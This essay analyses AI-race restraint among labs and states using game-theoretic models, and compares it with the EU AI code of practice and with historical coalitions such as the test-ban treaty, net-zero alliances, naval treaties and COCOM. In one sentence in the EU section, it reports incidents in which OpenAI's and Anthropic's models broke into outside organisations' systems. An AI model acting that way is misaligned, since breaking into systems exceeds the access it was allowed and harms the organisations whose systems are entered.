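If detection were immediate, L would be zero and d^L would be 1, so the condition would hold whenever R is at least as high as P. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion for two labs that can observe each other perfectly, provided the danger is not so high that the threat to race no longer deters. The labs can keep pace with safety research permanently if and only if each does at least as well when both do so as when both race.

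Labs cannot observe each other perfectly, because they develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and release, and find that for a middle range of danger, restraint can last only if the lag stays within a limit. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant rate of disaster whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, their formula gives a limit of about 0.09 time units when the disaster rate is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. (A time unit is how long a racing lab takes to advance its capability by one unit.) A 50% increase in danger therefore makes the limit about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators to shorten the actual lag.

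Detection may also be uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two states that have paused, where a secret advance succeeds unless the other side finds out in time. If the other side catches it with probability q, the cheat gets P with probability q and T otherwise. Compliance pays if:

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

This is the same fraction as before. Gan's illustrative payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1.0, so q has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. That threshold is surprisingly low and could mislead a designer. It is enough to deter a state that calculates in this way, but at that threshold a state that cheats anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

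Better monitoring can make a joint stop harder to begin. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If the delay tends to be too long, both may race until disaster, even though they would have stopped if each could see what the other was doing. But a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's stop also has a reason to wait and stop second. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other, a small improvement in monitoring can make waiting attractive enough to destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, though further improvement restores it. A fixed start date, with inspectors in both firms on that day, would probably avoid some of this trouble.

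### A prize that ends the game

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if there will be a later chance to punish. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a regulator that arranges deals between labs and excludes any lab that cheats. He argues that exclusion is a strong threat because a small group of labs can be nearly certain of dealing with one another again. That seems reasonable for routine deals, but a lab that expects to gain a decisive lead by cheating may not care about being excluded from later ones.

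The repeated-game condition can include this. Suppose that a cheat has probability w of winning outright before anyone can respond, after which it keeps T forever. Compliance then pays only if:

(1 − w) × d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, no amount of patience is enough if w, the chance of winning first, is above one half. A larger prize lowers that limit. If T were 21 instead of 5, the right side would be 18/20, and no amount of patience would be enough if w were above 10%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accordingly proposes comparing draft agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race.

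*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race for a decisive prize. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

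When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is short. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to its chance of disaster, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

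s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity. Under maximum enmity and with μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

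More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

The result on information is compatible with the case for monitoring because the two concern different kinds of information. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to enforce, so they can learn only how close their rivals are, and a close rival is a reason to take risks. Monitoring helps in a repeated game because it reveals whether a rival kept its promise. An inspector could sometimes report compliance without revealing capability, for instance by confirming that a training run stayed below a size limit. This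 would be difficult if the promise were to limit capability itself.

Gan's lab model gives a more recent estimate of the prize's effect. He adjusts it so that three labs put half their compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs the chance is 53%, and with four it is 81%. If the prize did not depend on who arrived first, as in a lottery, the three labs would cut research to 0.33% of compute and the chance would be 12%. All these figures come from an assumed scenario, and the 75% is itself an assumption. Removing the contest for first place closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, or 69% if the starting risk is 25%. In either case, an agreement to share the winnings could greatly reduce the temptation to leave.

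*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that no disaster, however terrible, would deter everyone when the winner takes nearly everything. Kapelko gives the model's formulas. Suppose development costs 1, the loser gets 10% of the prize, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each lab 10. Racing has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 4.2, yet the labs start racing once it is worth 1.6. If the disaster costs each lab 100, the prize must be worth more than about 29 for racing to have a positive expected value, but the labs still start racing at 1.6.

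The harm from a disaster cancels out because the lab that comes second suffers it too, with the same probability. This assumes that a lab cannot reduce the danger by holding back, since someone else will deploy the system just as unsafely. Fudenberg and Koh get a different answer because, in their model, a leader that pauses makes everyone safer for a while. So a lab's incentive to comply depends partly on whether it thinks its own restraint reduces the danger. It has more reason to think so if the coalition covers most of the serious developers.

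### Leaving while the others carry on

A pact with more than two members can survive a departure, so a lab may leave hoping to benefit from the others' continued restraint. In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and his co-authors set out two conditions for a stable cartel that economists now also apply to treaties. A coalition of k members is *internally stable* if no member would do better by leaving and facing the remaining k − 1. It is *externally stable* if no outsider would do better by joining and making it k + 1.

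In an invented example with ten labs, a lab that restrains itself loses 1 unit and brings a benefit of b units to each of the ten, including itself. If b is less than 1, no lab restrains itself alone. The members of a coalition decide together, so k members restrain themselves only if the benefit each receives from their joint restraint, k × b, is at least 1.

If b is 0.3, a coalition of four is stable. Each member gets 4 × 0.3 − 1, or 0.2. If one leaves, the other three stop contributing, because 3 × 0.3 is less than 1, and the leaver gets nothing. An outsider gets 1.2 without contributing, and would get only 0.5 by joining. A coalition of five would lose a member for the same reason.

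| Benefit b | Stable size | Gain per member | Total gain | Total if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |

Everyone joins the coalition only when there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating. When cooperation would be worth much more, two or four members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and everyone else prefers to stay out. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found this problem in treaties that no outside authority can enforce. He used one model in which the number of members and the terms are settled together, and another in which countries meet repeatedly and can punish cheats only in ways they would not later want to renegotiate. In both models, when many countries share the resource, a treaty achieves little more than having no agreement.

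Making the other members' promises more durable protects the public if one member leaves, but it also makes leaving more attractive. This is a problem for anyone who wants a coalition to pass the one-departure test. The four labs in the example stay because the other three would give up if any one left. If the other three had promised to continue regardless, any one lab would gain by leaving, because it would get 0.9 outside the coalition instead of 0.2 inside.

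Benefits that only members receive can remove the incentive to leave. If membership also brought each lab something worth x, such as access to scarce chips or shared safety research, no lab would gain by leaving a coalition of ten as long as x was at least 1 − b, or 0.7 when b is 0.3. Penalties for outsiders work in the same way. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. He considers trade restrictions for this purpose but warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. A separate difficulty is that whoever controls a members-only benefit may bargain over what they get in return for it.

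AI differs from Barrett's problem in ways that make cooperation both easier and harder. There are far fewer frontier labs than countries, and a pact between the United States and China might cover most of the leading developers. But while a country that leaves a climate treaty mostly saves money, a lab that leaves a slowdown may also gain a lead over those that stay. That lead would raise the payoff from leaving above anything in the table.

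### A pause can become less stable as it goes on

The repeated game assumes that the payoffs and the detection lag stay the same and that members would carry out the punishment. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* questions both assumptions.

The two states in that model agree to stop advancing while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day while the leader complies, it needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has up to that long to find out and respond. After a year of compliance, the follower has more chips and could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months. As this window shrinks, the leader needs more monitoring to keep the same 32% chance of catching a cheat in time.

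Neither state will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pact. On Gan's figures, the pact stops being worth its cost when the window falls to 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause, even though nobody has cheated and the gap in capability is unchanged. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to almost 32 months, and doubling it means the states never sign. The dates depend on invented national payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. If only the first to finish won, a cheating follower in this scenario would still lose. But the general point seems right, and it would apply to any pause that limits training without limiting chips.

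The threat to start racing again also has to be believable. Gan's example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe when both states race. A state that catches its rival cheating then gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming the race and 0.6 by waiting, so it resumes. If the chance were 60%, resuming would get it only 0.4, and it would do better to wait. Game theorists call this situation *chicken*. The rival could then cheat without fearing punishment, so a higher risk of catastrophe can make a pact harder to enforce even though it makes the pact more valuable.

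The model's results are least encouraging for evenly matched rivals. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as many chips, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is shorter than the 6.9 months the pact needs, so on these figures it would not be worth signing even on the first day.

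## Holdouts and the price of consent

A member can threaten to leave and, if the others would lose a great deal, ask for something in return for staying. A firm that hasn't joined yet can likewise ask for something in return for joining. How much either can demand depends on how much the others need its consent.

Suppose five firms can create a benefit worth 100 by acting together. The *marginal value* of one firm's consent is the benefit with that firm minus the benefit without it. If all five are needed, one refusal reduces the benefit to zero, so each firm's consent has a marginal value of 100. If any four are enough, the others still produce 100 after one refuses, so each firm's consent has a marginal value of zero.

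Sometimes only one member is essential. If the benefit requires Firm A and any three of the other four, A's consent is worth 100 and no other firm's is worth anything. ASML is in a similar position among makers of chip-making machines, which is one reason Washington has had to bargain with the Netherlands. It has also had to bargain with Japan over other tools.

When all five firms are essential, their marginal values add up to 500, but there is only 100 to share. A firm's marginal value is therefore the most it could ask for, and it will usually get less. Marginal values also change as firms decide. If any four firms are enough and one has refused for good, each of the remaining four is worth 100. If none has refused yet, two firms that agree to refuse together are worth 100 as a pair, even though neither is worth anything alone.

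### Why the last signature costs most

Suppose the five firms share the 100 equally and taking part costs each of them 10, so each gains a net 10. The benefit requires all five, and four have signed. If those four haven't spent anything yet, they would together pay up to 40 for the last signature, because that is their combined net gain. If each has already spent its 10 and can't get it back, they would together pay up to 80, because without the fifth firm each loses its full share of 20.

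| | The four have spent nothing | The four have spent 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay the fifth firm | 40 | 80 |
| Payment if both sides gain equally from the deal | 15 | 35 |
| What each early firm then has left | 6.25 | 1.25 |

If the fifth firm got the full 80, each early firm would end up 10 worse off than if it had never signed. A lab takes this risk if it cancels a training run before its rivals have signed, as does a chip designer if it adds a tracking device to its products before its competitors agree to do the same. Firms that foresee the problem may each wait to sign last.

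A deadline can raise the price further. Suppose the four could replace the fifth firm, but the delay would destroy half the benefit. They would then pay the fifth at most 40, since they could still get 40 by waiting. If a deadline leaves no time to find a replacement, the most they would pay goes back to 80. But a deadline can also weaken a holdout's position if the others will go ahead on that date without the holdout.

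Private information causes a different problem. Suppose nobody has spent anything, and the fifth firm's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 50, but only that firm knows which. The agreement is worth having even if the cost is 50, because the total cost is then 90 and the benefit is 100. But at that cost the firm needs a payment of at least 30 to join, because its share of the benefit is only 20.

If the four offer 30, the firm will accept whether its cost is 10 or 50, and they keep 10 between them. If they offer nothing, they keep 40 when the firm's cost is 10 and get nothing when it is 50, an average of 20. They therefore do best by offering nothing, although a worthwhile agreement then fails half the time. If they thought the higher cost was more than 75% likely, they would do better to pay the 30, and a firm whose cost was really 10 would collect money it didn't need. A low-cost firm therefore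 has a good reason to exaggerate its cost. Letting an outside accountant examine the firm's costs could help both sides.

### When payment will not help

The firms in these examples would all join for a payment the others could afford, but some holdouts would not. If joining cost the fifth firm 70, it would need a payment of 50, and the other four would pay at most 40. The agreement would then cost the five firms more in total than they gained from it. They couldn't reach a deal on their own, but a government might pay the difference if the public also benefited. A state that thinks its survival depends on a weapon may refuse any payment.

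A holdout that wants payment is often hard to distinguish from one that prefers no agreement, because both say the current terms are unacceptable. The best evidence is probably how the holdout responds when the others meet its demands. One that wants payment will eventually sign, while one that prefers no agreement will keep finding new objections, though a tough negotiator may also do that for a while. Offering more money to a holdout that prefers no agreement wastes time and teaches the other members that refusing can bring them better offers. It makes more sense to redesign the arrangement to work without that holdout, or to make staying out less attractive.

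### What a minimum participation clause does

Under a *minimum participation clause*, an agreement binds nobody until a stated number or share of actors has joined. If the agreement in the example required all five signatures, the first four signatories would have no reason to spend anything before the fifth signed, so the most they would pay for that signature would fall from 80 to 40.

The same clause can give a firm a veto it wouldn't otherwise have. If any four firms could produce the benefit, the fifth firm's signature would be worth nothing without the clause, but the others would again pay up to 40 for that signature if the clause required all five to sign. A threshold of four would protect the early signers without giving anyone a veto. But if the fifth firm still received its 20 without signing, each firm would prefer to be the one that didn't sign, like the labs in the earlier example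 that gained from others' restraint.

An entry-into-force clause can also set a threshold for something other than membership, such as emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so the treaty could take effect if one of them stayed out, but not if both did. After the United States rejected it in 2001, Russia could block it by refusing to ratify.

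Russia held out for something in return before ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that the deal would have a positive effect on Russia's position on Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, and the treaty came into force the following February. It is hard to know how much the trade deal mattered, since Russia also expected to profit from selling spare emission allowances.

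### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force only after ratification by all 44 states named in an annex. These are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a rule that would include India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear weapons programmes but had not joined the main non-proliferation treaty. They did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test.

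India objected that the treaty set no timetable for the existing nuclear powers to disarm. It also objected to the entry-into-force clause, which it saw as an attempt to force it to join. Because the Conference works by consensus, India was able to block the text there in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature that September, and the United States signed first. Article XIV still let India stop the treaty from taking effect.

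India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That September, with both countries under sanctions, their prime ministers told the UN General Assembly that they might accept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty within a year. Pakistan linked its decision to an end to the sanctions, which suggests that it wanted something in return for joining. India's motive is less clear. Its demand for a disarmament timetable looked like a condition for joining, but its tests suggest that it may have wanted to avoid any treaty that would stop it from testing.

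The US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. It needed 67 votes and got 48. Many opponents argued that the treaty was impossible to verify and that the United States might need to test its weapons again, so other countries could have offered little to satisfy them. The vote also weakened Washington's case for asking India and Pakistan to join. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

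That left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed but had no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Although more than 170 states have ratified the treaty, it is still not in force. It provides for conferences where ratifying states discuss how to speed up its entry into force, but these conferences cannot waive the requirement.

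Nine states still have to ratify before the treaty can enter into force, so nobody has much reason to offer India something in return for ratifying alone. Each of the nine can also cite another's absence as a reason to stay out, as Pakistan has done with India. Perhaps the drafters should have expected trouble, since even if each of the 44 states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only about 10%.

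The treaty has still had some effect. Its preparatory organisation built most of a planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected North Korea's tests. Between 1999 and 2025 North Korea was the only state to announce a nuclear test. But the major powers had already stopped testing when the treaty opened for signature, so it can't explain all of the restraint. States also can't use its on-site inspections until it enters into force.

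The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison because the same Geneva conference negotiated it a few years earlier. It needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which set the start date at 29 April 1997. After that date, states that had not joined would have no seat on the governing council, and the convention would limit their trade in certain chemicals. The US Senate approved it on 24 April. Russia, with the largest declared stockpile, joined that November, and nearly every state now belongs.

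The looser rule set a deadline that the United States could not postpone by declining to ratify. It was also risky, because 65 states with no chemical weapons could have bound themselves while the two largest possessors stayed out. The test-ban treaty passed 65 ratifications within about five years, so the same rule would have brought it into force by 2001, with Britain, France and Russia as members. But states might have been slower to ratify if doing so had bound them, since Britain and Russia were among those that had insisted on the stricter rule.

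### The EU code and the companies outside it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, has no minimum participation clause. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on companies that provide these models, and the code gives the companies a recognised way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the law presumes that a model is one of these if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

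Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025, citing legal uncertainties and accusing the EU of overreach, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's xAI then said it would sign only the safety chapter. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. This compromise was possible because firms can sign the chapters separately. If they had to sign the whole code or none of it, xAI's objections to the other two chapters might have kept it from signing the safety chapter as well.

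Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 other companies were among the first to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories later set up a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, to apply the code consistently. By September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Accexible, a small company on an earlier Commission list, was no longer there, but the largest signatories remained. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but its departure would not release the others from the code, and the law would still apply to all of them, including the company that left.

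Staying outside the code has disadvantages, at least on paper. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects non-signatories such as Meta to explain how their own measures comply with the law, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. When setting a signatory's fine, it can also count the commitments in that company's favour. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, its maximum fine would be nearly $5 billion, and a 10% reduction would be worth about $500 million.

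The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. So a company that refused to sign the code still has to account to the office for much the same things.

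It isn't clear that Meta has faced more scrutiny than the signatories. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she did not name them. She said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Meta did not immediately reply when asked whether it had heard from the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did receive requests, had both signed the code. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests followed incidents in which the two companies' models broke into outside organisations' systems. In those cases, the companies' conduct seems to have mattered more than whether they had signed the code.

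Signing the code is also a poor guide to who complies with the AI Act. The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data. Kieran Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries on a personal blog, found that Meta had filed the EU's standard form for its Muse Spark model, but Anthropic and Mistral, which signed the whole code, had not. This is one person's count, and companies may have filed since.

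### Did refusing give Meta any bargaining power?

The Commission did not much need Meta's signature, because the AI Act applied to Meta anyway. The code could start without it, and no other company's participation depended on it. The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU without asking each company to sign. Meta probably had more influence while the experts were still drafting the code, when the Commission would have wanted well-known companies to support it. A company could also gain real power by threatening to withhold a popular model from Europe, but it can make that threat whether or not it signs.

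There is little sign that the refusal won Meta easier terms. The EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. In July 2026, Meta signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to PPC Land, so it seems more likely that Meta disliked particular terms than that it wanted no agreement.

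Meta can reduce its duties under the Act by releasing open-source models, and so can companies that signed the code. The Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open and kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Constantin (2026) describes this in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* as the kind of split the exemption rewards.

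So Meta's refusal mostly changed how it had to meet the same duties. Using its own methods could still be easier if the regulator lacks the staff to check them. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, and a company that uses its own methods gives them more to work through than one that follows the code. A voluntary pact among labs would have less leverage than the Commission, because a lab that refused to sign would have no legal duty to do the same things another way. If the pact needed that lab, the lab could demand major concessions in return for joining.

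## Coalitions that broke, and what broke them

Most voluntary coalitions of firms have no law like the EU's AI Act to back them, so a member's promise stops binding it the day it leaves. Three of these coalitions collapsed between 2023 and 2025, all under legal or political pressure from the United States.

### Insurers and banks

Eight European insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021. Members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of the business they insured to net zero by 2050, according to Cadwalader's *Large Insurance Companies Leave Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* (2023). The alliance peaked at 30 members in March 2023. They collected about 15% of the world's insurance premiums, according to ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*. No American insurer joined.

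Munich Re, the world's biggest reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), left at the end of that month. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Republican officials in several US states had been arguing that climate alliances might break it. Munich Re's chief executive, Joachim Wenning, said the company could do little through the alliance without "material antitrust risks" and would pursue its climate goals alone, according to Family Wealth Report (2023). Zurich and Hannover Re left in April. The alliance still had 28 members late that month, according to Dyson (2023), including one that had joined the day after Hannover Re left. Three of the remaining founders, including AXA, which chaired the alliance, said they were still committed.

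AXA left four weeks later, on 25 May. In the meantime, the attorneys general of 23 US states had written to the insurers to raise antitrust concerns. Marsh (2023), in *Anti-ESG Rhetoric in U.S. Prompts Urgent Talks as Insurers Quit Climate Coalition*, dates the letter 15 May, while the Utah Attorney General dates it 16 May. Swiss Re withdrew on 22 May (Rives, 2023). The remaining members arranged an emergency meeting for 25 May, and Allianz and SCOR also left that day.

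That brought the number of departures to at least seven, according to *Allianz decides to leave net-zero insurance alliance* (Wilkes, Hübner and Sims, 2023). The article counts five founders among the seven, but six of them are on S&P Global's list of founders. By 7 June the alliance's website listed only 14 members.

The alliance therefore lost half its members in under six weeks. If each of the 28 had a 5% chance of leaving in a year, independently of the others, as in the earlier calculation, the alliance would have lost one about every eight or nine months. The departures clearly had a common cause. Each one probably also made others more likely, because it left fewer companies to share the legal risk and the political attention. In their letter, the attorneys general cited the early exits of Munich Re and Zurich as evidence that insurers were recognising the problem with membership.

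American officials could break up the alliance even though it had no American members. Many of the European companies that left earn a significant share of their premiums in the United States, according to S&P Global. A list of the governments that could reverse a member's decision should therefore include its home government and those of its largest foreign markets.

In April 2024 the United Nations, which had convened the alliance, replaced it with a looser discussion forum.

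The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was founded in April 2021, and its members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 banks with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

The banks also held out against legal pressure for longer. Mondaq's *Large Insurance Companies Leave Net Zero Insurance Alliance* describes how, in October 2022, 19 Republican attorneys general demanded information from six large American banks about their membership. All six stayed for more than two years, until Goldman Sachs left in early December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had all left by 7 January 2025. Several of Canada's largest banks left later that month,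 and HSBC and Barclays left in the summer.

The antitrust argument had hardly changed since 2022, but the incoming federal government was likely to support it. Lending to oil and gas companies may also have looked more attractive under a president who wanted more drilling, so it is hard to say how many of the departures were due to antitrust concerns.

The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. Its April 2025 guidance allowed more flexibility on climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). This probably did little for banks that feared lawsuits, because the legal risk came from membership rather than from how demanding the targets were. On 27 August the alliance's steering group opened a vote on replacing membership with published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). The remaining banks agreed, and the alliance closed on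 3 October.

The guidance is still available, and any bank can follow it alone. When the vote opened, Nordea said it would keep its 2050 target and the interim targets it had set using the alliance's criteria. But about ten weeks after leaving the alliance, Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target for the emissions it finances.

One big departure was enough to stop the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a related group of investment firms. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

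### A coalition that closed before anyone left

The World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM wrote shared, voluntary standards to help companies keep their advertisements away from illegal or harmful content online.

On 6 August 2024 X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued the World Federation of Advertisers and four of its members, Unilever, Mars, CVS Health and Ørsted. X claimed that they had organised an illegal boycott that cost it billions of dollars (ABC News, *Elon Musk's X sues advertisers over alleged 'massive advertiser boycott'*). Two days later the federation's Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) said it would stop its activities because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

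The coalition broke without any advertiser having to leave. It depended on GARM, the small non-profit that ran the standards, which an analyst counting members could easily miss. Unilever could have paid its lawyers for years, but GARM couldn't. Analysts applying the one-departure test should therefore include whoever does the coalition's shared work, and ask who would pay if that party were sued.

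Even a weak lawsuit can end a coalition if the defendant runs out of money before the court rules. When GARM closed, no court had found that it had broken the law. A federal judge later dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble because the case had nothing to do with Texas, where Rumble had filed it. The judge did not rule on whether the advertisers had broken the law, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

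### Naval limits between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited smaller warships, although France and Italy did not accept all of its terms.

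The Washington treaty would last at least until the end of 1936, and any member could end it for everyone, then or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end it on the earliest possible date. Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, regretted the decision but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). Japan left openly and within the rules. The treaty failed the first part of the one-departure test by design, because one member's notice released the other four.

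Japan left the naval treaty because its leaders no longer accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and its navy regarded the United States as its most likely enemy. Papers Past's *Naval Treaty* quotes The Times calling the exit from the treaty "universally foreseen". Japan said it still wanted a new treaty, with deep cuts based on its own proposals, according to Papers Past's *Full Security*. It wanted the same upper limit for all the major navies. The United States and Britain refused, and Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936.

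In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States still signed a treaty that limited the size of each warship, though not the number. It reduced the largest permitted battleship gun to 14 inches, on condition that Japan and Italy accept the same limit by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit went back to 16 inches. The treaty also let its members exceed the tonnage limit if a country outside it did. In 1938, after Japan would not say what it was building, the three governments raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan had already started work on the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. The Second World War ended the remaining limits in 1939.

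The naval limits on battleships lasted almost 15 years, including Japan's two years of notice. That notice was useful because a large battleship took about four years to build, so Japan's rivals could respond before any new Japanese ship was ready. Two years' notice would be at least as useful in AI, where a lab can train a model in months, but that speed would also make a lab much less willing to stay bound for so long after deciding to leave.

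Governments could count a rival's warships under the naval treaties, but they could not easily check how heavy each ship was. Italy's Zara-class cruisers weighed well over 11,000 tons, above the treaty limit of 10,000. Japan built the Yamato behind screens and kept the size of its guns secret. A treaty that limits AI chips would have a similar problem, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre more easily than they can work out what someone trained on them.

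### An export-control group that survived cheating

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in 1950. Its members agreed on lists of weapons and advanced technology that they would not sell to communist countries. By 1987 its 16 members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Australia became the 17th in 1989.

COCOM had little formal power. It made decisions by consensus and had no regulatory apparatus of its own (Los Angeles Times, *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*). Its decisions weren't legally binding, so each government had to enforce them through its own laws.

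In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut quieter propellers for its submarines, and no COCOM member could legally supply them. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four, with computer controls from the Norwegian arms firm Kongsberg. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* lists their price as $17.4 million. The sellers told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a less capable model, which COCOM allowed, and would be used to improve an electric power utility.

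The deal dates from 1981, but the public did not learn of it until 1987. Tech Insider's *COCOM Officials Meet on Curbing Exports to Eastern Bloc* cites an estimate of $4 billion to $7 billion for improving Western submarine detection. That is 230 to 400 times what the Soviet Union paid for the machines. The true cost is uncertain, partly because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Still, a firm has a strong incentive to cheat when it keeps the revenue from a sale and bears almost none of the damage.

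Firms from Japan, France, Norway, the United States and other countries had also apparently broken the rules over the previous 15 years, according to Tech Insider's *U.S. Seeks Support for Strengthening Of Export Controls at Cocom Meeting*. COCOM still lasted until 1994.

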